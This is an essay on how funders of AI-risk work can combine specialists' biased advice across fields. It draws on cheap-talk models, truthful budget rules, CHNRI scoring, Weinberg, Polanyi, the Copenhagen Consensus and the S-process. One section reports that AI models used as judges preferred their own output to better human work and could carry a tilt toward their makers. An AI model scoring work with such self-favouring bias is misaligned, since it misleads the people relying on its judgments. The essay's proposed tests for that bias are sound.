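If field A is 10 times as good as the benchmark, its specialist is right and the funder's corrected value of 2.0 is badly wrong. The correction works on average over many claims of the same kind, but it is hardest on the people who know the most. Discounting their knowledge can make funding decisions worse. Li estimates that ignoring insiders' influence would have lowered the quality of NIH-funded research by 2–3%. The funder can remedy this by discounting claims less when specialists show their evidence. If A's specialist could reduce the noise from 0.5 to 0.2, the corrected value would rise from 2.0 to 2.9 without any change in the claim.

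The funder may also discount the same claim twice. A specialist might start with a raw estimate of 50, decide that it is too good to be true, and report 10. If the specialist started from the same prior as the funder, the funder should correct the 10 only for bias and not shrink it again for noise. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, similarly allows a smaller adjustment when there is firm evidence that an estimate already includes a thorough analysis of the risks. A funder could ask specialists how they arrived at their numbers.

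A funder with the wrong prior can also discount a claim too much. If the prior comes from ordinary charities, the funder would judge even an exceptional field to be fairly ordinary. But dropping the prior altogether would leave the funder believing every large claim again.

Selection effects are harder to handle. A funder needs to subtract the specialists' average error, whether it comes from self-interest or from who chose the field, but can't tell how large that error is just from the gap between specialists' and outsiders' ratings. In the earlier example of 1,000 people rating a risk, subtracting the whole gap would give roughly the right answer, because the people who joined the field were those who had overestimated the risk. If they had joined because they had seen better evidence, subtracting the gap would replace a correct rating with an incorrect one.

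Finally, specialists can respond to a discount by claiming more. For the corrected value to be 10, field A's specialist would have to claim that the field was about 460 times as good as the benchmark. Few people would go that far, but doubling a claim is easy when it is so hard to check. Transport budgets have a related problem. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance warned that managers tend to spend whatever money is available, including the money added to allow for optimism. To address this, the Treasury says officials should usually keep this contingency money out of the project's own budget.

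Discounting every claim by the same proportion doesn't solve the problem of inflated claims, because it penalizes honest specialists. Suppose a funder learns that specialists usually double their figures and starts halving all of them. In the model with three equal fields, halving returns the doubled claims to their true values. If only one field's specialists are honest, that field gets 20% of the budget instead of 33%, which gives its specialists a good reason to start exaggerating too.

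## Can a funder combine claims so that exaggeration does not pay?

A funder who discounts every claim gives specialists a reason to claim more. Economists have studied several ways to avoid this by choosing the question, or the rule for combining the answers, so that a specialist gains nothing by exaggerating. Some of these methods have proofs, but the proofs cover only people who misreport what they believe or want, not specialists who sincerely overrate their own field. Most of the methods also fail if specialists coordinate.

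### What a biased adviser can still tell a funder

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who knows more but wants something different. Economists call such advice "cheap talk" because the adviser gives up nothing by offering it and the listener can't check it.

Suppose the right grant for technical safety could be anything from $0 to $10 million, with every amount equally likely. A specialist knows the right amount but wants $1 million more, and the funder knows about this bias. If the funder believed the specialist's number, the specialist would add $1 million. If the funder subtracted $1 million to correct for this, the specialist would add $2 million. The specialist would offset any correction in the same way, so the funder can't trust an exact number.

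The specialist can still credibly say whether the right grant is below or above $3 million. The funder then gives the average for that range, which is $1.5 million or $6.5 million. If the right grant is $2 million, the specialist would like $3 million, which is closer to $1.5 million than to $6.5 million. Exaggerating would bring in $6.5 million, far more than even the specialist thinks sensible. (The boundary is $3 million because a specialist whose right grant is $3 million would want $4 million, halfway between the two grants.) This advice reduces the funder's typical error (root mean square) from $2.9 million to $1.8 million.

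A specialist with a smaller bias can credibly give more detail. One who wants only $0.5 million too much can distinguish three ranges: below $1.33 million, $1.33 million to $4.67 million, and above $4.67 million. The top range is the widest, so the funder learns least when the specialist asks for a lot. The Danish grant reviews described earlier also gave funders more reason to trust experts' criticism than their enthusiasm.

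If the bias is more than $2.5 million, the funder learns nothing. The same is true if the specialist wants as much money as possible, because the specialist would then say the same thing whatever the truth was. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, adds that advice can always become worthless, because if a funder ignores all advice, specialists have no reason to make it accurate, and the funder is then right to ignore it.

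A funder who can keep a promise does better by letting the specialist choose the grant, up to a limit. In the example with a $1 million bias, the best limit is $9 million. The specialist takes $1 million too much whenever the right grant is below $8 million, but the funder's typical error falls to $0.9 million. This works only if the funder does not trim the grant afterwards, even though the request reveals how much was needed. It works badly with a specialist who always wants more, because they would take $9 million every time.

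### Why a ranking is easier to believe than a score

A funder can avoid much of the problem by asking for a ranking of several options. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) gives the example of a professor who wants every student to get a job. An employer has little reason to believe the professor's praise for any one student. But the professor can't rank one student higher without ranking another lower, and so can't exaggerate the merits of them all.

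Suppose a technical safety researcher ranks five projects in their field, and the right grant for each is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10 million. The funder can then give the projects $1.7 million, $3.3 million, $5 million, $6.7 million and $8.3 million, from lowest-ranked to highest. The typical error is about $1.7 million per project, slightly smaller than the funder could achieve with the two-range answer about a single grant. The error stays the same even if the researcher wants every project to get far too much. It falls to $0.9 million with 20 projects, and with enough independent projects the funder can learn almost everything the researcher knows from the ranking.

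The researcher will rank projects honestly if two conditions hold. First, the researcher and the funder must both want better projects to get more money. Ranking a weak project above a strong one would then move money to the weak one, which neither wants. Second, the projects must be alike in other respects, so that the researcher has no favourite and the funder doesn't expect any one of them to be better beforehand.

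The second condition does not have to hold exactly. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, the adviser wants each of two options to be overfunded by the full width of the scale, which would be $10 million here. The funder can still learn something from the adviser's comparison of the two, as long as the adviser cares less than 1.67 times as much about one as about the other. If the adviser wants half as much overfunding, the limit rises to three times. The funder has to allow for the known favourite when interpreting the comparison, and learns less about that option as the favouritism grows.

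A technical researcher probably strongly favours their own field, so their ranking of technical safety against governance is suspect. Their ranking of governance against biosecurity is more credible, as is their ranking of technical projects by different groups if they have no ties to any of those groups. But neither ranking would show whether technical safety as a whole deserves more money. Chakraborty and Harbaugh make a similar point about stocks. An analyst's ranking can show which stocks will do better than others, but not whether the entire market will rise. If technical researchers overrate every technical project by the same amount, their rankings of those projects will be accurate but won't reveal the bias.

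Funders should also insist on a ranking without ties. Suppose a funder supports any project it expects to be worth at least 6 out of 10, and a specialist knows the value of three projects. A ranking without ties implies expected values of 7.5, 5 and 2.5, so only the top project gets money. If the specialist instead ranks the top two as tied, each has an expected value of 6.25 and both get money. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that this could explain why some elite universities inflate grades or withhold them from employers.

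Other sources of money can also distort a ranking. A professor may rank a weaker student first if the stronger one is likely to get a job anyway. In AI safety, a specialist who expects Coefficient Giving to fund the best project could likewise rank the second-best first for a smaller funder.

In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh extend the argument to advisers who don't care about the truth and only want to influence the decision, and show that even these advisers can always make some credible comparison. Wolitzky doubts how robust this result is. Such advisers are honest only because they are indifferent between the possible answers, so a slight private preference, such as one for a friend's organisation, could determine what they say.

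Asking several advisers can help, because each can report on matters where their own bias has no effect. A limited budget undermines this. If technical safety and governance share a fixed sum, Wolitzky explains, an adviser who favours one can leave more money for it by understating what the other needs. Economists have proved that a funder in roughly this position can't reliably get the whole truth from two biased advisers, but they know much less about how much of the truth the funder could get.

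### Combining proposed budgets

A funder could instead ask each specialist to divide the whole budget and then average their proposals. Suppose a technical, a governance and a biosecurity researcher each want 80% for their own field and 10% for each of the others. If they all say so, each field gets a third. If the technical researcher instead claims to want 100% for technical safety, that field gets 40% and the other two get 30% each. This is closer to the 80/10/10 split the researcher wants, so the researcher gains by exaggerating. If all three exaggerate in this way, each field gets a third again.

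The median is harder to manipulate. The three proposals for technical safety are 80%, 10% and 10%, so the median is 10%, and it stays at 10% if the technical researcher raises the 80% to 100%. The medians for governance and biosecurity don't change either. But the three medians add up to only 30%, which leaves 70% of the budget unallocated.

If the funder scales the medians up to total 100%, researchers can again gain by exaggerating. Suppose the three researchers want these splits between technical safety, governance and biosecurity: 60/30/10, 20/70/10 and 10/10/80. The medians are 20%, 30% and 10%, which become 33%, 50% and 17% after scaling. If the technical researcher claims to want 90/10/0, the median for governance drops to 10%, and technical safety gets 50% after scaling, up from 33%.

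In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) solved this by adding imaginary proposals, which they call phantoms, before taking each median. With three real people, there are four phantoms. In the version they call independent markets, all four start at 0%, which makes every median zero. The funder then leaves one at 0% and raises the other three, keeping all four evenly spaced, until the medians add up to 100%.

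The next table applies their worked example to the three fields. The mean and the ordinary median are there for comparison.

| | Technical safety | Governance | Biosecurity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A wants | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Adviser B wants | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Adviser C wants | 90% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Mean | 47% | 33% | 20% | 100% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 10% | 110% |
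| Median with phantoms at 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |

If adviser C claims to want 100% for technical safety, the mean rises to 50%, but the result with phantoms stays at 40%. In the earlier example, where each researcher wants 80% for their own field, the phantoms end up at 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Every field gets a third, whether or not one researcher exaggerates.

Freeman and colleagues proved that nobody can gain by misreporting if a person's unhappiness with a budget is measured by adding up the differences, in percentage points, between that budget and the one the person wants. With the phantoms fixed, a false report can only move a median further from what the person wants or leave it unchanged. The phantoms then have to move so that the budget adds up to 100% again. This can help the person who lied, but never by more than the first change hurt them.

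The proof therefore assumes that people dislike an extra percentage point for a rival field as much as a missing one for their own. Adviser B wants 50/50/0 and gets 40/40/20, which is 40 points away in total. By claiming to want 100/0/0, B can change the result to 50/25/25. Technical safety then gets exactly the share B wanted, but the total difference rises to 50 points. The lie therefore leaves B worse off under the assumed preferences, but a specialist who cares mainly about technical safety would prefer the new result.

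Under the rule, a report is truthful if it states the budget a person wants, even if they want it because of bias toward their own field. Someone who cares only about technical safety would therefore be truthful in asking for 100% of the budget to go there.

The rule also gives a lot of power to whoever picks the panel. Freeman and colleagues designed it to be proportional, meaning that if everyone wants the whole budget for a single field, each field's share equals its share of the panel. Six technical researchers, three governance researchers and one biosecurity researcher would produce a 60/30/10 split. That is fair when citizens are dividing their own taxes. A foundation that wants to know which field does the most good would mostly be getting back its own guest list. (A later section describes how the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process combines its recommenders' judgements.)

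Other ways of moving the phantoms are equally truthful but have different faults. One of them minimises the panel's total unhappiness. If 100 people want everything for technical safety and 99 want everything for governance, it gives technical safety the entire budget, whereas independent markets would give it 50.3%. But independent markets can depart from a consensus. If two advisers both want 80% for technical safety but want the other 20% to go to different areas, independent markets gives technical safety only 60%, although both would prefer to give it 80% and split the rest equally. Freeman and colleagues showed that no phantom rule can be proportional and also always avoid results that everyone would agree to change. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) later found truthful rules of other types, but proved that known limits on the fairness of phantom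 rules also apply to them.

The proof also covers only cases where one person lies. In the example of three researchers who each want 80% for their own field, suppose the technical and governance researchers agree to claim 50% for each of their two fields and nothing for biosecurity. The result changes from a third each to 40% for technical work, 40% for governance and 20% for biosecurity. Both researchers get closer to the budget they want, and biosecurity loses two-fifths of its money. In a field as small as AI safety, two specialists could easily reach that agreement without thinking of it as cheating.

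### Keeping people out of decisions about their own share

The technical researcher in these examples still influences how much technical safety gets. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) describes a rule that removes this influence. Each person reports only how the others' shares should compare, and the report does not affect that person's own share. If all the reports are consistent with one another, everyone gets the share that the reports imply.

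With three fields, only one formula meets these requirements:

technical safety's share = 1 / (1 + *g* + *b*)

Here the biosecurity researcher says governance's fair share is *g* times technical safety's, and the governance researcher says biosecurity's is *b* times technical safety's. The other fields' formulas work the same way.

Suppose everyone thinks technical safety deserves twice as much as either of the other fields. Then *g* and *b* are both 0.5, and technical safety gets half of the $10 million. Governance and biosecurity get $2.5 million each. Now suppose the technical researcher instead says governance deserves three times as much as biosecurity. Technical safety still gets $5 million. Governance gets $3 million and biosecurity $1.67 million, which leaves $330,000 unspent.

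The funder can't simply share out the remainder. Dividing it in proportion would raise technical safety to $5.17 million, so the technical researcher would have gained by disagreeing with the others. With three participants, some money is left over unless the reports agree exactly. This may be less of a problem for a foundation, which can save the money for next year, than for business partners dividing a profit.

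De Clippel and colleagues found rules that always spend the whole budget when there are four or more participants. Suppose an information security specialist joins the panel as its fourth member. The funder divides the $10 million into four parts of $2.5 million and assigns one to each specialist. For the technical researcher's part, the funder ignores that researcher's report, uses the other three people's reports to set the shares of the other three fields, and gives technical safety whatever is left. The funder does the same for the other parts and adds up the results.

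If everyone thinks the four fields deserve equal shares, each gets 25%. Suppose the technical researcher alone says that governance deserves twice as much as biosecurity or information security. In a version that combines reports with geometric means, governance then gets about 29%, biosecurity and information security get about 23% each, and technical safety still gets 25%.

Honest reporting is the best strategy only for someone who cares only about their own share. A technical researcher who also likes governance can exaggerate its merits without losing any of their own share. Specialists can also agree to exaggerate the merits of each other's fields. Suppose all three researchers in the smaller panel believe the fields deserve equal shares. If the technical and governance researchers each say that the other's field deserves three times as much as biosecurity, they get 43% each and biosecurity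 gets 14%. Their reports are consistent with the biosecurity researcher's honest report that the other two fields deserve equal shares, so there would be no unspent money to alert the funder.

The method also assumes one participant for each share. If two technical researchers on the panel were separate participants, each could recommend more money for the other. To prevent this, a funder would have to treat everyone from one field as a single participant and give them no influence over that field's share.

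A larger drawback is that people with no special knowledge of a field set its share. The technical researcher knows the most about what another $1 million would achieve in technical safety, but the rule excludes their view on that subject alone. Li's study of the NIH suggests that the benefit of such knowledge can slightly outweigh the harm from the bias that comes with it. A funder could let specialists present evidence about their own field before the others report, although specialists would face no penalty for exaggerating in those presentations.

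### Many scorers and fixed criteria

Health researchers have often used a simpler method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI). A panel of 15 experts developed it between 2005 and 2007 with World Bank funding. According to *Research priorities to reduce the impact of COVID-19*, researchers have used it in more than 100 published studies.

The organisers first define the health problem, the population and the period in which they want results. They invite experts to suggest research questions, then merge similar ones into a list of up to 200. The experts score every question against fixed criteria. The five standard criteria are whether research could answer the question, whether the result would be effective, whether anyone could deliver it, how much disease it would prevent and whether it would reduce inequality. Averaging the answers gives each question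 a score from 0 to 100. Other groups, such as patients or members of the public, can then set the weight of each criterion.

Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, reviewed the method's first 50 uses, which had an average of 48 scorers each. They argue that no single participant can have undue influence. With 48 scorers, a person acting alone who raises their score for a favourite question from 50 to 100 adds only about one point to its average. But averaging does not remove a bias that all the scorers share.

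In an earlier paper with the same main title, Yoshida, Cousens and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that researchers may score their own preferred areas highly. They call the choice of scorers a "double edged sword", because organisers often invite the most productive researchers, who are also the most likely to win the resulting grants. They again rely on a large group to limit this bias.

They also report that researchers gave priority to new technology, while people who manage health programmes gave priority to research on putting existing treatments into practice. This looks like own-field preference, yet each group was more cautious where it had the most experience. Researchers were less optimistic than managers about whether research could answer a question, but more optimistic about whether anyone could deliver and afford the result. This suggests that a funder could ask each group to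 score only the criteria it knows about, which CHNRI allows.

Who is on the panel therefore affects the ranking, and organisers don't fully control who takes part. In an exercise on newborn health, they invited about 400 programme managers and 200 researchers, but only 91 people completed the scoring. In one on childhood pneumonia, 45 of 200 invited researchers did. Yoshida and colleagues warn that people may be more likely to reply if they know the organisers and share their views, and that inviting more people doesn't fix this. Rankings change little once 30 to 50 people have scored, but a biased panel can also produce a stable ranking.

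Outsiders could counteract the scorers' shared preferences by weighting the criteria, but only 13 of the first 50 exercises involved outsiders. Weighting also can't correct scores that are too high on every criterion.

The evidence that CHNRI limits self-interest comes mostly from its design. *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa*, an early use of the method, credited systematic scoring with limiting personal bias, but called for more representative scorers and for checks on whether the chosen priorities reduce disease. Ten years later, Rudan and colleagues still considered it very difficult to evaluate how well different ways of setting priorities work. The pneumonia exercise compared 158 questions about pneumonia only with one another, so it couldn't show whether pneumonia research deserved more money than malaria research.

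A foundation could ask technical, governance and biosecurity researchers to score a single list of projects from all three fields. Suppose the projects are equally good, but everyone gives projects in their own field 80 and all others 50. With 30 technical researchers, 10 governance researchers and 10 biosecurity researchers, technical projects would average 68 and the rest 56. If the foundation averaged the scores within each group first and then across the groups, every project would get 60.

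The foundation would still have to decide what counts as a group. If it treated research on the inner workings of models, on testing them and on keeping them under control as three separate fields, technical researchers would have three votes out of five instead of one out of three. Technical projects would lead again, by 68 to 56. Budgets with phantom votes and impartial division have the same weakness, because their results also depend on how many participants each field gets. Specialists who can't gain by exaggerating their scores could still gain by persuading the funder to count their field as several.

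## Should outsiders compare the fields instead?

All of these methods leave the comparison between fields to people who work in them. A funder could instead ask people with no stake in any of the fields. Outsiders have less reason to exaggerate, but they know less, and in Li's NIH study knowledge seemed to matter slightly more than bias. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did.

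### Weinberg: ask the neighbouring fields

The American government's spending on research and development rose from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre for nuclear research, thought this growth had let officials avoid choosing between fields. Weinberg (1963), in *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, tried to prepare for the day when they would have to. (AI risk funders may be in a similar position now, since their combined budget is on course to triple this year.)

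Panels of specialists advised the government on each field, and Weinberg complained that on these panels "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". The members knew who did good work, but they always argued for more money for their field.

Weinberg therefore divided the decision into five criteria. The two internal criteria, which need specialists to judge, are whether the field is ready for rapid progress and whether its researchers are good. The three external criteria, which Weinberg thought mattered more, are whether the research serves a worthwhile technological goal, whether it helps other sciences, and whether it serves human welfare.

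Weinberg argued that people in neighbouring fields can judge better than insiders whether research helps other sciences. A panel on high-energy physics should include some low-energy physicists, and a panel on nuclear energy should include people from conventional energy. A field deserves more support if other fields can't progress without its results.

The foundation with $10 million could use the same division. Technical researchers would say which safety projects are ready and who could do them. They would also say which of their existing tests achieve little because no law makes companies run them. Governance researchers would say which technical results they are waiting for, such as a test reliable enough for a regulator to require. A governance researcher who wants the money could deny needing anything from technical safety, but would then have to explain how a regulator could check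 that companies comply.

Weinberg used his five criteria to grade five fields. Molecular biology got an A+ for its value to other sciences. High-energy physics did badly, because few other fields needed its results and it used up brilliant people. He thought his own field, nuclear energy, was so useful that it deserved strong support even if it got very low marks on two of the criteria, its people and its value to other sciences. He admitted to being "not unbiased" about it, and he was grading it on questions that he thought insiders answer badly.

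In *Two Open Letters*, Weinberg and Victor Weisskopf, the head of the European particle physics laboratory CERN, argued in 1964 over the low grade for high-energy physics. Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria but thought his field did well on them, since protons and neutrons make up all ordinary matter and so their structure concerns every science. Weinberg replied that few scientists were waiting for the answer, whereas the lack of a theory of the atom had held up much of physical science before quantum mechanics.

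Agreeing on criteria doesn't remove specialists' bias toward their own field if they then grade themselves. But Weinberg's reply suggests asking which particular project in someone else's field can't proceed without a given result, a question that is harder to answer with generalities.

That question is unfair to research whose uses appear late. Weinberg conceded that nobody could have guessed nuclear magnetic resonance, a discovery in physics, would become an important tool for chemists. He proposed applying the external criteria only to expensive science, and supporting cheap research as long as the field was ready and the researchers were good. A foundation could likewise leave the choice of its smallest grants entirely to specialists.

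Forty years later, Bromley, who had advised President George H. W. Bush on science, still recommended this approach in *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* (2003).

Unlike physics and biology, technical safety and governance are supposed to serve the same goal, reducing AI risk. Weinberg covered this case in a second paper, in 1964, where he argued that research with a practical aim should compete for money with other ways of achieving that aim. His example was a budget of $200 million a year to slow population growth in India, which could pay for research into better contraceptives or for handing out existing ones. Weinberg had noticed that scientists asked to solve a social problem usually recommend more science, so he wanted non-scientists on the panel too. By the same reasoning, technical researchers shouldn't be the only people deciding how much of an AI risk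 budget goes to research.

Weinberg also warned that practical research drifts. Ten years after a promising start, people may continue a project because it interests them, while still calling it applied. A funder could check for this in technical safety by asking what a company or regulator would do differently with the result.

### Polanyi: follow the best people

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that nobody needs to compare whole fields, because scientists can judge work in the areas next to their own. An astronomer can assess some physics, and a physicist some chemistry. These overlaps form a chain from astronomy to medicine, which Polanyi believed kept standards roughly equal across the sciences. He concluded that funders should follow scientific opinion and move money from areas that produce little to the "growing points of science".

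His main evidence was a failed attempt to do otherwise. In 1945 a British government committee asked the Royal Society, the country's academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list, which he found vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent universities a letter recommending seven new schools of research, but the letter seems to have had almost no effect. Polanyi concluded that a central authority can't improve on what scientists do by themselves. One unsuccessful committee is weak evidence for such a general claim, and Polanyi had thought the exercise pointless from the start.

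He preferred to let universities hire the most distinguished person available, whatever their speciality. Manchester had filled its chair of physics this way four times in a row, each time with someone from a rare branch of the subject. (One of them was Ernest Rutherford, who worked on radioactivity.)

Fields within AI risk do overlap. People who design tests, write technical standards or draft laws work between those who study the inner workings of models and those who negotiate treaties. Most of the researchers in Bo and colleagues' survey identified with more than one area. But small errors compound along a chain of comparisons between neighbouring fields. Suppose it takes four comparisons to get from one end to the other. If most people in the middle trained in technical work, and each overrates the more technical neighbour by 20%, the technical end will look about twice as valuable,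 relative to the other end, as it is (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1).

Funding the fields that attract the best people also works poorly when funders influence where those people go. AI risk funders pay for training programmes and salaries, so talented newcomers will tend to join whichever field already has money. A funder who followed them would largely repeat last year's budget, as the NIH seems to do.

Polanyi was writing about science pursued for its own sake, and set aside research in industrial and government laboratories. He thought the practical uses of pure science were impossible to foresee. On a BBC programme in January 1945, a few months before the atomic bomb, he and Bertrand Russell couldn't name any technical use for relativity. This unpredictability is a good reason to let technical researchers choose among basic research projects, but it doesn't help a funder decide between technical safety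 and governance. Weinberg's questions suit that decision better, because the most impressive research may not be what reduces the risk most.

### Eight economists and $50 billion

The Copenhagen Consensus is a well-known attempt to have outsiders compare very different causes. In 2004 a Danish institute directed by Bjørn Lomborg asked eight economists, three of them Nobel laureates, how they would spend an extra $50 billion to improve the world. Specialists wrote a paper on each of ten problems and its possible solutions, and two critics responded to each paper. The economists discussed each paper with its author and critics, then ranked the proposals in private. The final order was the median of their rankings.

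According to Copenhagen Consensus (2005), the panel considered 38 proposals but ranked only 17, because it had too little information about the others. The ratings below come from the Minneapolis Fed's *Copenhagen Consensus priority proposals*.

| Rating | Proposals, best first |
|---|---|
| Very good | Controlling HIV/AIDS; providing micronutrients such as iron; free trade; controlling malaria |
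| Good | New farm technologies; small-scale water technology; community-run water and sanitation; research on using water in farming; making it cheaper to start a business |
| Fair | Easier migration for skilled workers; better nutrition for infants and children; fewer underweight births; basic health services |
| Bad | Guest-worker programmes; an "optimal" carbon tax; the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases; a stricter carbon tax |

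The panel gave $27 billion to HIV/AIDS, $12 billion to malnutrition and $13 billion to malaria, for a total of $52 billion, slightly more than it had. It expected the HIV/AIDS money to prevent nearly 30 million infections by 2010, at about $900 each.

The unranked proposals show how a similar exercise could neglect AI governance. The economists thought better government was of "paramount importance" to poor countries, according to the Copenhagen Consensus statement of results. Yet they left four of the five proposals for improving it unranked, because the costs would depend on each country's institutions. They also ranked nothing on education, civil war or financial stability, though they would have put measures against civil war very high if they had been confident that any would work. A panel on AI risk might well rank a technical project with a budget and a deadline, and leave out a treaty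 because nobody could estimate its chances of success. A funder who then supported only ranked proposals would be treating those the panel couldn't assess as if they were worthless.

Another of the panel's choices, ignoring the cost of overcoming political resistance, would have the opposite effect. That choice helped free trade reach third place. Political resistance is probably most of the difficulty with an AI treaty, so ignoring it would make governance look far too cheap.

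### What the economists brought with them

In *Seeking a global solution*, Sachs argued that the panel's ranking didn't follow from its own evidence. The paper on climate change estimated that a carbon tax would bring benefits worth twice its cost. Both critics also supported early action, though they wanted it to be more gradual. The panel still rated all three climate proposals as bad. It was interested in a carbon tax that would start low and rise, but didn't rank one because it hadn't examined one in detail. Sachs suggested that if the panel had had more time, the headline might have been that it supported a carbon tax.

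Sachs blamed the choice of participants. The panel had no natural scientists or public health specialists, and economists wrote nine of the ten papers and almost all the critics' replies. The panel had only five days to discuss the proposals. Sachs thought that people without experience in health had exaggerated the difficulty of expanding basic health services. The panel ranked that proposal 13th, although the specialist's paper put its benefits at 3.9 times the cost.

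Economists weren't neutral about climate change either. In Nordhaus's survey ten years earlier, they had expected far less damage from warming than natural scientists did. A panel of only one of those groups takes a side in the dispute, even if none of its members works on climate.

Sachs had a stake too, because one of the proposals he defended was close to his own work. He had chaired a World Health Organization commission whose task force found large benefits from expanding health services. He is also an economist, which makes it harder to attribute the whole ranking to his profession's assumptions.

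Sachs's other main objection was that the budget was so small that it favoured cheap, narrow projects over large ones. The $50 billion, spread over five years, was about 0.03% of rich countries' annual income. His objection is fair if governments could have spent more, but a foundation with only $10 million should ask what that sum can do.

The panel's specialists also warned that some proposals depended on each other. The paper on disease said that programmes against HIV/AIDS and malaria would need stronger health services to succeed, yet the panel ranked those programmes 12 and 9 places above the health services. A ranked list can't easily show that one project depends on another. The same problem would arise if a panel ranked a safety test and the law requiring it as separate projects.

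A second round in 2008 ranked much the same proposals at the bottom, while HIV/AIDS fell from first place because of progress since 2004, according to Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently*. The fall is encouraging, since a panel judging marginal value should rank a problem lower once others have done much of the work. The similar rankings at the bottom are harder to interpret, because the economists could have shared the same assumption in both years.

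An AI risk funder could copy the procedure with a more varied panel. Technical, governance and biosecurity researchers would each write a paper making the case for their own field, and at least one critic of each paper would come from a rival field. The judges could include an economist, an engineer, a former regulator and someone who has run a public health programme. If one judge in four holds a mistaken assumption, the median will move much less than if all of them do. The panel could also recommend small grants to study proposals it can't yet rank.

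### AI systems as judges

AI systems might compare the fields more cheaply than human outsiders could. A model has no career in governance or biosecurity, and it can compare hundreds of proposals in an afternoon.

The best AI bots now forecast about as well as skilled people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, so a funder would need to choose bots by their record.

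The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion in July 2026, although its human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company says that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, but acknowledges that the sample is small. It sells superforecasters' services, so this is a kind of priority claim. It also says that Metaculus's professionals led the models "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, which matches the 2024 and 2025 results but not those from 2026.

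Good Judgment's point that the Metaculus questions are all short-term is more important here. A bot's record on them, like a human forecaster's, may not carry over to claims about which field should get priority. Bots could still forecast smaller outcomes for every applicant, such as whether a project will finish on time. The funder could then see which specialists are consistently more optimistic about their own field's projects than the bots' forecasts, and whose forecasts turn out to be right.

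Judging the quality of research is a different skill. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the latest results, from November, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

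That preference could distort a grant round, because many applicants now write with AI. Suppose a model scores any proposal it helped write one point higher, and it helped with 80% of technical proposals but only 40% of governance ones. Technical proposals would then lead by 0.4 points on average even if the two sets were equally good. Models have also learned about each field largely from its specialists' writing, so a model may repeat the opinions of whichever field publishes the most.

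The companies that make the best models also have a stake in the answer. Strict regulation would cost OpenAI, Anthropic and Google money, while some technical safety research helps them sell their products. The OpenAI Foundation is a large funder of AI risk work and owns part of OpenAI. None of this shows that any company has trained a model to favour one field, though a slight bias could arise without anyone intending it.

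A funder can test for such a tilt more easily in a model than in a person. It could give the same model two versions of a proposal, one for a rule that would restrict the model's maker and one for a rule that would restrict a rival, and compare the scores. It could repeat this with models from several companies, including models whose weights anyone can download. Human reviewers would notice that the two versions were nearly identical, but a model can score each one in a separate session without having seen the other.

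The funder could also have a model score old applications and check whether its scores predict how the projects turned out, as Franzoni and colleagues did with Danish reviewers. The model's training data may include the results of older projects, so the test should use only grants whose results came out after training ended. Passing the test would show only that the model can pick good projects, not that it can compare fields.

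## How do AI risk funders weigh specialists' advice today?

The AI risk funders that have explained their methods deal with specialists' bias toward their own fields mainly by choosing whom to trust, rather than by correcting their advice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets each recommender direct part of the money in a grant round. Coefficient Giving divides its budget between causes and then relies on its own specialist staff. Specialists can gain under both arrangements by exaggerating their field's importance.

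### How the S-process spends a donor's money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". It asks recommenders about marginal value directly:

1. Applicants first seek a quick "speculation grant", which guarantees them a place in the round. About 40 people can approve these, each from a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000, according to Manifund.
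2. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do at every level of funding. The curve slopes downwards because applicants pay for their best plans first.
3. The recommenders meet, vote on what to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.
4. The donor draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much the donor values letting that person direct another dollar.
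5. Software spends the money. As *Introducing Lightcone Commons* explains in describing a newer platform that uses the same method, everyone takes turns giving to the best opportunity left on their own curves.
6. The donor can adjust the results before settling the final grants.

Suppose a donor trusts two recommenders equally and lets each direct $1 million. Their curves are straight lines that start at these values and fall to zero:

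| Applicant | First dollar, recommender A | First dollar, recommender B | Value reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lab | 10 | 0 | $3 million |
| Treaty institute | 0 | 10 | $3 million |
| Testing group | 6 | 6 | $1 million |

As A gives the lab $1 million, the value of the next dollar falls from 10 to 6.7. That is still above the testing group's 6, so A gives that group nothing. B gives all its money to the treaty institute for the same reason. The testing group ends up with no funding, although its average rating of 6 is the highest of the three.

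The Fund deliberately designed the S-process to favour "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that everyone likes. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, but that doesn't stop it. In 2025, at least two disowned a grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, which still got $667,000.

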